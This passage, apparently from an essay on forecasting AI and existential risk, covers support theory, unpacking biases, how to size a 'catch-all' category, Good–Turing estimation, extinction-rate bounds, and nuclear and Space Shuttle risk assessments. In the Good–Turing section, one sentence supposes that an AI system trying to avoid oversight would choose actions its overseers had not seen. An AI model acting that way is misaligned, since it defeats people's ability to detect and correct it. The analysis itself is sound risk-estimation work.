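Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of *support*, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

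P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate the theory with homicide. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same event, but the longer description usually gets at least as much support. Judging the two kinds of homicide separately and adding their support gives a total that is at least as high again:

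s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger).

Replacing a general description with a list of its parts is called *unpacking*. The two inequalities correspond to two things an analyst might do: mention the members of a category but still ask for one probability, or ask for a separate probability for each member. In the car experiment, adding detail under a branch resembled the first and had little effect, while splitting a branch resembled the second and had a clearer effect.

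Support theory explains why people are likely to make a catch-all too small. Suppose a basement pump has failed, and its owner wonders whether the cause was one of three faults the engineer listed or something else. If the listed faults have a support of 6 and "something else" has a support of 2, he will give "something else" a probability of 2/8, or 25%. The engineer then mentions power cuts, bad wiring and a stuck float switch as examples of "something else". If its support rises to 4, its probability rises to 4/10, or 40%, even though neither the owner nor the engineer has learned anything new about this pump.

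Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 115 students and staff at Stanford University. Participants read about students at another university, all of whom majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each question, they learned one course that a student had taken and estimated the probability that the student had a particular major. Each participant judged all four majors for each of four courses, with the questions mixed together so that it wasn't obvious that the four probabilities for a course should add up to 100%.

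Only 7 of the 115 participants gave the four majors probabilities that added up to 100% or less. When participants considered psychology, they merged the other three majors into "not psychology" and gave that category less support than the three would have received separately. If the evidence supports all four majors equally and people discount the alternatives by half, the three alternatives count as 1.5 instead of 3. Each major then gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the total is 160%.

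The totals were also higher for courses that a separate group of students had rated as closely related to the social sciences (statistics and Western civilization) than for French literature and modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the *enhancement effect*. Evidence that fits every possibility makes each one look more likely when people consider it alone, even though exactly one of them must be true.

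The same could happen when people judge what the main cause of an AI catastrophe would be. News that AI systems have become more capable might make loss of control, deliberate misuse and accidents each seem more likely to be the main cause. The news could be a good reason to raise the probability of catastrophe, but the shares of the different causes still have to add up to 100%.

*Medicine in words and numbers* describes an experiment in which participants read three medical cases and, for each, estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of a catch-all, "other". Some saw a longer list that broke "other" into specific diagnoses. The probabilities added up to more than 100% in all three cases with either list, and the excess was greater with the longer one. The mechanics had to divide exactly 100 cases, and their catch-all shrank, but these participants could give any probability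 to each option, so the total grew instead.

*Quantum Probability Explanations* cites a 2004 finding that unpacking a category into one unlikely example and a remainder can lower its judged probability, which contradicts support theory. A person who is asked about "rats chewing the cable, or any other cause" may think about the rats and dismiss the whole category. Support theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them should add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report that such totals can fall below 100%, and their own experiments found totals above and below the correct figure.

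These exceptions limit the theory more than they threaten its main result. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* counts the disjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts, among the most reliable findings about human judgment. But it says researchers have yet to establish the robustness of the errors people make with two opposite possibilities.

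### When unpacking makes the estimate too high

Naming the members of a category can raise the probability people assign to it. The longer list gives a better answer if people had forgotten some of the members, but their separate judgments can also add up to too much when nobody has forgotten anything.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* presents a model in which this happens. A person estimates the probability of an event by imagining *N* cases and counting how often the event occurs. Since a few imagined cases are a poor guide, she hedges toward 50%, as if she had also seen α cases in which the event happened and α in which it didn't. If the true probability is *P*, her average answer will be

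(N × P + α) / (N + 2α).

Suppose *N* is 18, α is 1 and the true risk of some disaster is 2%. If she judges the disaster as a whole, she will say 6.8% on average. If she instead judges five mutually exclusive routes that cover every way it could happen, her answers will add up to 26.8% on average. Each additional route adds five percentage points of hedging. In general, for *M* such routes, the sum exceeds her judgment of the whole by (M − 1) × α / (N + 2α). Experiments have found that the gap grows with the number of parts, as the model predicts.

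If the analyst forgot some routes when she judged the whole, the sum of the parts is probably closer to the truth, but if she hedged on every part, her estimate of the whole is probably closer. The car experiment can't show which estimate is closer, because it had no true failure rates to compare with the answers. For very unlikely outcomes, the earlier example of the 95 AI scenarios gives another reason to distrust long lists.

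In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose training forecasters to avoid "sub-additivity traps". In one example, a forecaster rates a war somewhere in the world as less likely than her separate figures for each region imply. The paper argues that consistency checks are especially valuable for extreme events, because forecasters get so little feedback on their accuracy.

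Karger and colleagues also suggested an exercise called Blindspot Spotting, in which two teams try to predict each other's views about where forecasters are most likely to be surprised. The researchers didn't know whether the exercise would improve the forecasts or just inflate the probability of the scenarios the teams discussed.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 80 experts. In a follow-up post, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) describe how unstable estimates of very small probabilities are. People often treat an unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters could judge tiny probabilities consistently,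 and whether they could judge them accurately in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. Until such tests give results, the evidence for unpacking effects in extinction forecasts comes mostly from experiments on more ordinary topics.

Surveys of AI researchers offer indirect evidence that descriptions matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 survey Kauk reanalyzed used three versions of its question about extinction or disempowerment. One asked about future AI advances in general, another about humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third about AI advances within the next 100 years. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. Some difference is reasonable, because the second and third versions cover only some of the catastrophes that the first covers. Answers to these narrower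 questions should therefore be no higher than answers to the general one. If a narrower question gets a higher answer, its wording has probably brought to mind something that the general question didn't.

The answer scale could also matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University an adapted version of the general question, with ranges to choose from. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% among the AI researchers, who had written in their own numbers. The ranges may have contributed to the gap, but so may the self-selected audience, the changed wording and the more than two years between the surveys. Karger and colleagues recommend a method that lets forecasters choose their own cut-off points instead of giving them preset ranges.

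### How to ask the question

An analyst can guard against both errors by judging the whole and the parts separately. For example, she might first give a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by some date. On another day, without looking at that figure, she might give 4% to loss of control, 3% to deliberate misuse, 2% to accidents in critical systems and 1% to everything else. If the categories don't overlap, the four figures add up to 10%. Asking one group of people about the whole and another about the parts would make it harder for either answer to influence the other.

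Before she judges "everything else", she should read a few examples of what it might include, so that she doesn't treat it as empty. The examples should be reasonably plausible, given the finding that an unlikely one can lower the probability people assign to the whole category. She should also ask for one probability for the category, since a separate figure for each example would add more hedging.

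She then has to reconcile 6% with 10%. Averaging them would ignore why they differ. If she hadn't thought about accidents when she judged the whole, she has a reason to raise the 6%. If she had all the categories in mind from the start, the extra four percentage points probably come from hedging, and she should lower her estimates for the parts.

Ratios can make it easier to spot a mistake that is hard to see in the percentages. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, Stan Pinsent suggested showing forecasters what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics is saying that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk. The analyst's figures imply that nine out of ten AI catastrophes would come from the three categories she named. If she doesn't believe that, her 1% for everything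 else is too low, whatever the total.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of reflection helps. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) had people forecast an outcome directly, work through its parts, and then reconsider their first answer. Most (69%) kept it. Those who changed it improved their Brier score, which measures the squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, by an average of 0.05. But they chose to revise and may have had the most to correct, so the result doesn't mean that everyone should revise.

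Some theorists object to giving the catch-all a probability at all. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* contrasts the economist G. L. S. Shackle with the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who proposed a category for "other" scenarios within an ordinary probability estimate. Shackle thought such a category could deal with unknown possibilities only if the measure of uncertainty didn't have to add up to a fixed total. He proposed measuring how much each outcome would surprise a person. An analyst could then admit that an unlisted route wouldn't surprise her much without having to rate the listed ones as more surprising.

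Shackle's measure doesn't divide a fixed total among the possible causes, so the listed causes don't shrink the catch-all the way they did for the mechanics. But it also doesn't produce the probability required for an overall estimate. An analyst who wants that probability needs evidence beyond her own intuitions, such as how often earlier lists in other fields turned out to be incomplete.

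## Sizing the catch-all from past discoveries

Very few people have published a probability for the existential risks that nobody has identified. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that unforeseen risks from human activity will lead to an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30, a third of his 1 in 10 for AI. Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) had given a much lower figure of 0.1% for "unknown consequences".

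| Cause, over the next century | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0–10% |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| Asteroids | 0.0001% | 0.00013% |
| Unforeseen or unknown causes | 3.3% | 0.1% |

Pamlin and Armstrong's figures are for an "infinite impact", roughly the end of humanity or a collapse of civilization with no recovery, while Ord also counts a permanent dystopia. This difference probably explains little of the 33-fold gap between the two catch-alls. Both are still large compared with the risks listed beside them. Ord's equals his figure for engineered pandemics, and Pamlin and Armstrong's is at least ten times their figure for any named risk except AI.

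Pamlin and Armstrong also gave a 5% chance of an unknown event destabilizing society so badly that an infinite impact could follow. Together, their two figures imply that about one in fifty such events would lead to an infinite impact.

Others had asked for a catch-all without giving a number. The philosopher John Leslie warned in *The End of the World* (1996) of a nasty surprise from new technology, comparable to the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Nick Bostrom included a catch-all category in *Existential Risks* (2002) because he thought it foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk. Dickens (2020), in *The importance of unknown existential risks*, found numerical estimates only from Ord and from Pamlin and Armstrong.

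### What the figures rest on

Pamlin and Armstrong say their 0.1% rests on experts' best guesses, since there are no data. Their category includes possibilities that each sound far-fetched, such as a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, or computer games so addictive that people die rather than stop playing. They argue that many of today's accepted risks would have sounded just as ridiculous in the past, and that many tiny probabilities can add up to a substantial one.

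They also think that when experts call a speculative danger extremely unlikely, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the experts' models are wrong. Their figure therefore seems to mix a catch-all with an allowance for argument failure. An analyst who used it as a catch-all and then allowed separately for argument failure would count some of the risk twice.

Ord explained his 1 in 30 in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He didn't go lower because so many of the largest known risks were discovered only recently. He was less able to say why the figure shouldn't be higher, but he noted that a century is fairly short and thought there was a decent chance that humanity would get better at managing all such risks in that time. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added that Ord's named categories already cover computing, the life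 sciences and much of physics, which may not leave much else. These reasons favor a moderate number, but they would support 1 in 15 or 1 in 60 about as well as 1 in 30.

Neither catch-all is meant for an estimate of AI risk. Ord's 1 in 10 covers a catastrophe from unaligned AI by any route, including routes nobody has thought of, and his 1 in 30 covers risks other than AI. An analyst whose listed AI routes add up to 5% can't add Ord's 3.3 percentage points to cover the AI routes she missed, but she could use the reasoning behind his figure.

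### What a list from 1930 would have missed

In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. They would also have missed engineered pandemics and AI, which depend on genetic engineering and computers, and even some very old dangers, such as asteroid impacts. Ord told 80,000 Hours that scientists didn't confirm until 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, or propose until 1980 that one killed the dinosaurs.

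We can use Ord's own figures to estimate how much such a list would have left out. His figures for named causes add up to about 15.7%, of which AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war account for 13.4 points. Even if the scientists of 1930 had listed every other cause, they would have missed about 86% of that total. To make up for it, they would have needed a catch-all six times as large as the combined risk on their list. Ord's catch-all is only about a fifth of the combined risk on his. He must therefore think that his list is far more complete than theirs would have been, or that the coming century will produce fewer dangerous surprises.

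Nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, but scientists didn't discover *nuclear winter* until the early 1980s, when they recognized that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. People had worried long before then that nuclear war might end humanity, and Ord doesn't think they were wrong to, even though they hadn't found the main mechanism. A direct estimate of the chance that nuclear war would end humanity could have allowed for an unknown mechanism, which a sum of the risks from blast and fallout would have left out. An analyst who adds up detailed mechanisms therefore needs a larger catch-all than one who judges a broad category as a whole.

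Dickens separates dangers that are already possible but unnoticed, such as nuclear winter in 1970, from those that will become possible only with future technology, such as AI in 1930. A catch-all for AI catastrophe by 2030 mostly has to cover unnoticed dangers from systems that exist or soon will, whereas one for 2100 also has to cover systems that nobody can yet describe. The catch-all should therefore grow as the date moves further away, and it may need to grow faster than the listed risk.

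An analyst can run Ord's test on AI by taking an old list of routes to an AI catastrophe and working out how much of today's estimate it covers. Suppose she has put 5% on her listed routes, and a list from ten years ago covers 4 of those 5 percentage points. The old list missed 20% of the risk she now sees. If she thinks her own list is about equally incomplete, the total should be 5% / 0.8, or 6.25%, leaving 1.25 points for the catch-all. This may be too low, because the old list also missed every route that people still haven't discovered, or too high if she has overestimated the new routes.

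### Why new risks may look larger than they are

Dickens raises several objections to his own argument. The most important for sizing a catch-all is that a newly discovered risk may look large because no evidence has yet lowered people's first guess. Ord gave the example of asteroids. Someone who had just learned how violent an impact can be might think it a very plausible way for humanity to end. She would lower her estimate after learning that humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries.

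Astronomers have since lowered it much further. According to Ord, the chance of being hit by an asteroid at least 10 kilometers across is about one in 1.5 million in an average century. For the next century it is at most a hundredth of that, because astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is on course to hit. No comparable evidence exists for AI or engineered pandemics. If the newest risks look largest only because they are the least studied, past discoveries are better evidence of how often people find new things to fear than of how much danger their lists left out.

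During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The project's scientists checked and concluded that it wouldn't. Bostrom still counts this as the first existential risk that humans created, given what people knew at the time. But a list of risks from 1930 that omitted it wouldn't have underestimated the physical danger, because there was none.

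The objection weakens the argument from 1930 but doesn't defeat it. If Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are all three times too high, the share of total risk that the 1930 list missed falls from 86% to 67%. Dickens isn't persuaded by the objection, because he thinks modern technology is too different from anything in the past for humanity's long survival to be very reassuring. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once.

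A later reduction also doesn't prove that the first guess was too high. Suppose an analyst correctly gives each of ten new technologies a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first fifty years. If the risks are independent, there is a 74% chance that none of them does. If none does, people would probably lower their estimates for all ten after fifty years, even though the analyst had been right about every one. A better test of her first guesses is whether later research into how each technology works tends to lower them by more than it raises them.

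Dickens also considers whether the known categories might already cover every existential risk. He tried to write a complete classification and gave up after about a dozen categories, one of which was a worldwide loss of the desire to have children. He thought categories at that level of detail were too vague for anyone to tell where the danger would come from or how likely it was.

He finds an objection about AI the most convincing, although he isn't confident in it. A superintelligent system could take control of the future away from humanity, and an unknown technology might not be able to do anything as serious. A friendly system might also prevent most other disasters, including unknown ones.

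His remaining objection is that society may put much more effort into reducing risks before the unknown technologies arrive. That effort could prevent some dangers, including ones nobody has named, even though it wouldn't make the list of dangers more complete.

### Estimating the unseen from a record of cases

When past discoveries can be counted, their pace can show how close a list is to complete. Astronomers estimate how many asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometers across are still undiscovered from how the rate of new detections changes over time. According to Ord, they think there are about 920 and have found 95% of them, so about 46 remain. Ord suggested that someone plot the dates when people discovered each existential risk, to see whether there are few left to discover. He didn't think there were particular signs of that.

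Statisticians have a more exact method for a record of cases sorted into types. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next case will be of a type not yet seen is

P(new type) ≈ n₁ / N,

where N is the number of cases and n₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If an analyst has records of 200 incidents and 12 types appear only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%.

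The formula counts types seen once because an incident of such a type would have been new to the rest of the record. If any one incident is removed, its type still appears among the other 199 unless that type occurred only once. Repeating this for all 200 incidents gives 12 whose type is missing from the rest, so a record of almost the same size would have lacked the next incident's type 6% of the time.

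The 6% is uncertain. Another 200 incidents from the same source could easily have contained 8 or 16 types seen once, which would give 4% or 8%. The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides incidents into types. Five broad categories would probably each contain many incidents, giving an estimate of zero, while treating every incident as its own type would give 100%. She should therefore choose the categories before she counts, and make them about as detailed as the routes in her risk estimate.

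Published applications of this method to AI incidents are hard to find, although several databases collect incident reports. An estimate from such a database would give the chance that the next *reported* incident is of a new type. It would miss kinds of harm that companies keep private or that nobody recognizes as AI incidents. Several reports of one event, or of the same fault in several products, could also make a type look more common than it is and lower the estimate.

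The method also assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose the 200 incidents all involved chatbots, and that next year 30% of incidents will involve agents that act on their own. If half of the agent incidents are of new types, the chance of a new type rises from 6% to about 19%, an increase the analyst could not have predicted from the old record.

Opponents who choose their methods cause a similar problem. A criminal who knows that a bank blocks every familiar type of fraud has a reason to invent a new one. If every type in the bank's records has occurred more than once, the estimated chance of a new type would be zero, even though someone might be about to try one. An AI system trying to avoid oversight would have the same incentive to do something its overseers hadn't seen.

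For catastrophes, the most serious limitation is that the estimate counts every incident equally. It gives the chance that the next incident is of a new type, but not the chance that such an incident is disastrous. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year and 6% of them are of new types. If each of those 60 has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.006%. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the risk is 0.6%. The incident record can't show which chance is closer to the truth, because it contains no catastrophes.

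Someone could instead treat published scenarios as the cases. The review mentioned earlier took 95 catastrophe scenarios from 58 documents. If many of them appeared in only one document, the next document would probably add a new one. That would be a good reason to keep reading, but the number of single-document scenarios would only measure how completely the review had covered published ideas.

### A limit from humanity's survival

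We can put an upper limit on the total natural risk of extinction without listing the individual risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) did this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A high natural extinction rate would have made surviving that long very unlikely. If the risk had been 1% per century, for example, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion.

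They assume that the yearly extinction rate, μ, has been constant, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Over 200,000 years, a rate of one in 87,000 gives a 10% chance of survival, and a rate of one in 14,000 gives about a one-in-a-million chance. They treat one in 87,000 as an upper limit with modest confidence and one in 14,000 as an upper limit with near certainty. A longer track record would lower both upper limits.

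| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly limit, modest confidence | Same limit per century | Yearly limit, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern humans (Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil (Morocco) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 |

"Modest confidence" means that if the rate were one in 87,000, the chance of surviving this long would be 10%. It doesn't mean the true rate has a 90% probability of being below that limit, because a probability for the rate itself would also require a prior.

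These limits apply to all natural causes combined, including unknown ones, so subtracting the listed risks gives the most that unlisted natural routes could add. Ord's figures for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars add up to about 0.01% per century. Under the 0.11% limit, unlisted natural routes can add no more than about 0.1%, a small fraction of Ord's 3.3% for unforeseen human-made risks.

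The main objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived for at least that long, however dangerous its world is. Many others might have died out before then. This is an *observer-selection effect*, and it could make natural risks look much lower than they are.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection with four models of how long it takes a species to become capable of science. In the simplest, this depends on one chance event, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible. Even if the event would take billions of years on average, correcting for the selection effect raises the limits by less than a factor of two. Where extinction is a constant danger, the few species that develop science mostly do so early. If a species typically lasted 1,000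 years, those that developed science would usually have a record of about 1,000 years, so a record of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

The selection effect becomes severe if science can't arrive early. In the most extreme of the four models, science always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time is close to 200,000 years, humanity's survival so far gives almost no information about the extinction rate. In one of the other two models, the chance of developing science rises over time, and in the other, several steps must happen in order. Both come close to the same result when their settings make an early arrival almost impossible.

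Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible. The several-step model makes humanity's record unsurprising at an extinction rate of one in 14,000 only if it has about 16 steps and less than a one-in-a-trillion chance that science arrives within the first 10,000 years. They think nobody could be that certain. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If the timing varied that much between groups of humans, a much earlier start for science seems possible.

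They also checked the limits against records that depend less on humans being around to study them. The highest mammal extinction rate they cite is 1.8 per million species-years, or about one in 560,000 a year for a single species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both are consistent with the limits from the human record, although the mammal rate is slightly above the strictest limit, one in 870,000, which starts from the origin of *Homo*. Ord remains cautious about reasoning from observer selection and told 80,000 Hours that some theories of it would create problems for claims in his book.

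### Why the limit doesn't cover new technology

The limit holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen during human history. Humanity had no nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI systems in its first 199,900 years, so we can learn very little about those dangers from its survival through that period. Ord allows that past survival is slightly reassuring, because whatever helped people live through ice ages and other shocks might also help them survive a man-made disaster.

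Some risks are only partly natural. A new disease can start in animals and then spread by plane, which is why Ord doesn't count pandemics as natural. The limit still helps, because it shows how much modern life must have raised the risk for a given estimate to be right. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by at least 870 under their strictest limit.

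The same calculation can rule out little for a recent technology, because its record is short. At the 10% level, the limit on the yearly rate is about 2.3 divided by the number of years survived. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the limit is about 2.8% a year, which would allow a 94% chance of extinction over a century. For a technology in wide use for four years, the limit is about 0.58 a year, which would allow a 44% chance of extinction in any one year. Survival so far can't exclude risks this high, but that doesn't suggest the real risks are anywhere near these limits.

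A rough estimate of human-caused extinction risk can easily exceed the limit for natural causes. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk in that year alone was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

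Pamlin and Armstrong mention an argument that could also cover unknown technologies. Astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, even though the galaxy seems to have had enough time and suitable planets to produce them. One explanation is that intelligent life usually destroys itself before it can spread between the stars. Evidence for that explanation would raise estimates of the total risk to humanity, including from causes nobody has listed. Pamlin and Armstrong call such estimates very speculative, since intelligent life may just be rare. The argument is even weaker for AI, because a system that destroyed its makers might itself spread through the galaxy, where astronomers might see it.

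## Sizing the catch-all from engineering experience

Nuclear engineers and NASA have calculated accident risks for complicated machines and then operated those machines for decades. Where accidents were more common than calculated, the ratio of the actual rate to the calculated rate suggests how large a catch-all such calculations need.

### How engineers add up risk

The standard method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, breaks a possible accident into a chain of failures. For a nuclear plant, analysts start with a disturbance to normal operation, such as losing power from the grid. They draw an *event tree*, which branches according to whether each safety system works or fails, and use fault trees to estimate the chance of each failure. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years on average, its backup generators then fail one time in 100, and its last means of cooling the reactor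 then fails one time in 50. That path leads to a damaged core at a rate of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or one in 100,000 per year. The plant's *core-damage frequency* is the sum of the rates for every path that ends in core damage.

The total covers only the paths that analysts drew. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term *completeness uncertainty* for doubt about what the model leaves out. Its handbook on the subject, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), distinguishes omissions that analysts know about from those that nobody has recognized. For example, analysts may know that a plant's assessment has no earthquake model, or that it leaves out the effects of aging because there is no agreed way to model them. They may also choose not to count something that could help prevent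 an accident, such as the main system that feeds water to the plant.

Analysts deal with a known omission by adding it to the model or by showing that it is too small to matter. They can dismiss a danger that is physically impossible, such as an avalanche in the middle of a desert. Otherwise they can use a *bounding analysis*, which assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood. For example, the engineer with the basement pump could assume that every burst water main on her street floods the basement. If a main bursts there once in 2,000 years, the omission adds at most 0.05 percentage points to her 5.9% estimate.

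Many small omissions can still add up. In one of the tests Drouin and colleagues give for fires, analysts can drop a compartment only if it contributes less than one in 10 million per year to the core-damage frequency. Together, the dropped compartments should also contribute less than 5% of the total core-damage frequency from fires.

None of this works for routes that nobody has thought of. Drouin and colleagues leave those to "other methods, such as safety margins" and suggest no figure for them. In its answers to common questions about risk assessment, the NRC acknowledges that analyzing thousands of accident sequences reduces this incompleteness but doesn't eliminate it. An analyst who wants a number has to look at how accurate past assessments were.

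### Nuclear power

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first comprehensive assessment of nuclear plants, estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compare this estimate with the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, so three accidents gave a rate of about 1 in 5,000, four times the predicted rate. Reactors have since run for more than 5,000 additional reactor-years without a core melt, which lowers the rate to about 1 in 7,000 and the ratio to about 3.

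Benjamin and colleagues trace the gap to things the assessment left out. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing the problem, a possibility the 1975 study hadn't considered. At Chernobyl, operators caused the accident through actions of a kind that risk analyses didn't cover. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and a single accident in 15,080 reactor-years is close to the predicted rate. One would expect this if the listed routes had about the right probabilities but the list was incomplete. However, one accident is very little evidence about a rate, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too.

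They also suggest that the ratio was as high as 10 in the early years, because the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years. That figure is less convincing, since ending a count soon after an accident makes the rate look high.

The ratio also depends on which accidents are counted. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, but they had a common cause. The Chernobyl reactor was very different in design from the American reactors in the 1975 study. Some counts include less famous accidents, for a total of eight. The table shows how much these choices change the ratio, with every row using the same 15,080 reactor-years.

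| What counts | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year | Ratio to the predicted 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima only | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 2.7 |
| Adding Chernobyl | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Counting Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 |
| Including less famous accidents | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 10.6 |

Chance could explain some of the gap. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents by the end of 2012. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a more cautious prediction of 1 in 10,000, which implies roughly one core-damage event over the industry's history. The actual count is three to five. At that rate of 1 in 10,000, three or more accidents in 15,080 reactor-years would have had about a 19% chance. The record is much stronger evidence against the 1975 prediction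 than against the cautious one.

The NRC objects to using pooled accident counts to estimate the risk at today's plants because it treats them as "exchangeable", as if they had the same design and operating conditions. Plants differ, and they have made major safety improvements over time. This is a good reason not to apply the 1 in 5,000 figure to a particular plant, but it is a weaker defense of the old predictions, which were too low for the reactors operating at the time unless the industry was unlucky. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) mentions experts who go further and say that each reactor is so unusual that nobody can assign it a risk.

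The data are also incomplete. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has a severity scale for nuclear events but doesn't publish a historical database of them. The paper's own database has more than three times as many accidents as studies that relied only on the agency's ratings. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, use a large database of *precursors*, events that could have led to an accident but didn't. Precursors are much more common than core melts, so they provide more data, but someone still has to model how likely each one was to become an accident.

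Newer reactor designs have much lower predicted rates. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites manufacturers' estimates of one core-damage event in 1.6 million years for the EPR and one in 2 million years for the AP1000. Showing from experience, with 95% confidence, that the EPR's rate is no higher than estimated would take about 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or 12,000 years for a fleet of 400 reactors. Omissions also matter more when the calculated risk is this low. A single unlisted route with a rate of 1 in 100,000 years would make the EPR's total risk 17 times the calculated one.

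### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose about one.

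NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate had been right.

Formal assessments of the Space Shuttle didn't steadily approach the right answer. According to Benjamin and colleagues, a 1982 study based on engineering judgment gave a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a 1983 study that relied more on failure data gave about 1 in 35. NASA's own partial assessments gave 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998. The full assessments that followed *Columbia*'s breakup in 2003 gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

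NASA analysts then used what they had learned to estimate the risk at the time of each earlier launch. They put it at 1 in 12 for the first flight. At that rate, the chance of 24 successful flights before *Challenger* was only 12%, so NASA was lucky if the estimate is right. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%. Later, a change in how NASA applied foam to the external fuel tank unexpectedly raised the risk by about 80%.

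To find out how much of this risk an assessment at the time would have missed, Benjamin and colleagues recalculated it as if neither accident had happened, replacing the hindsight probabilities for debris strikes and solid rocket failures with the much lower ones from the end of the program. The full hindsight risk was about five times the recalculated risk just before the 25th flight, on which *Challenger* was lost, and about three times just before the 87th. These ratios depend on an assumption about what analysts would have believed, because nobody had made such a detailed assessment before the 25th flight.

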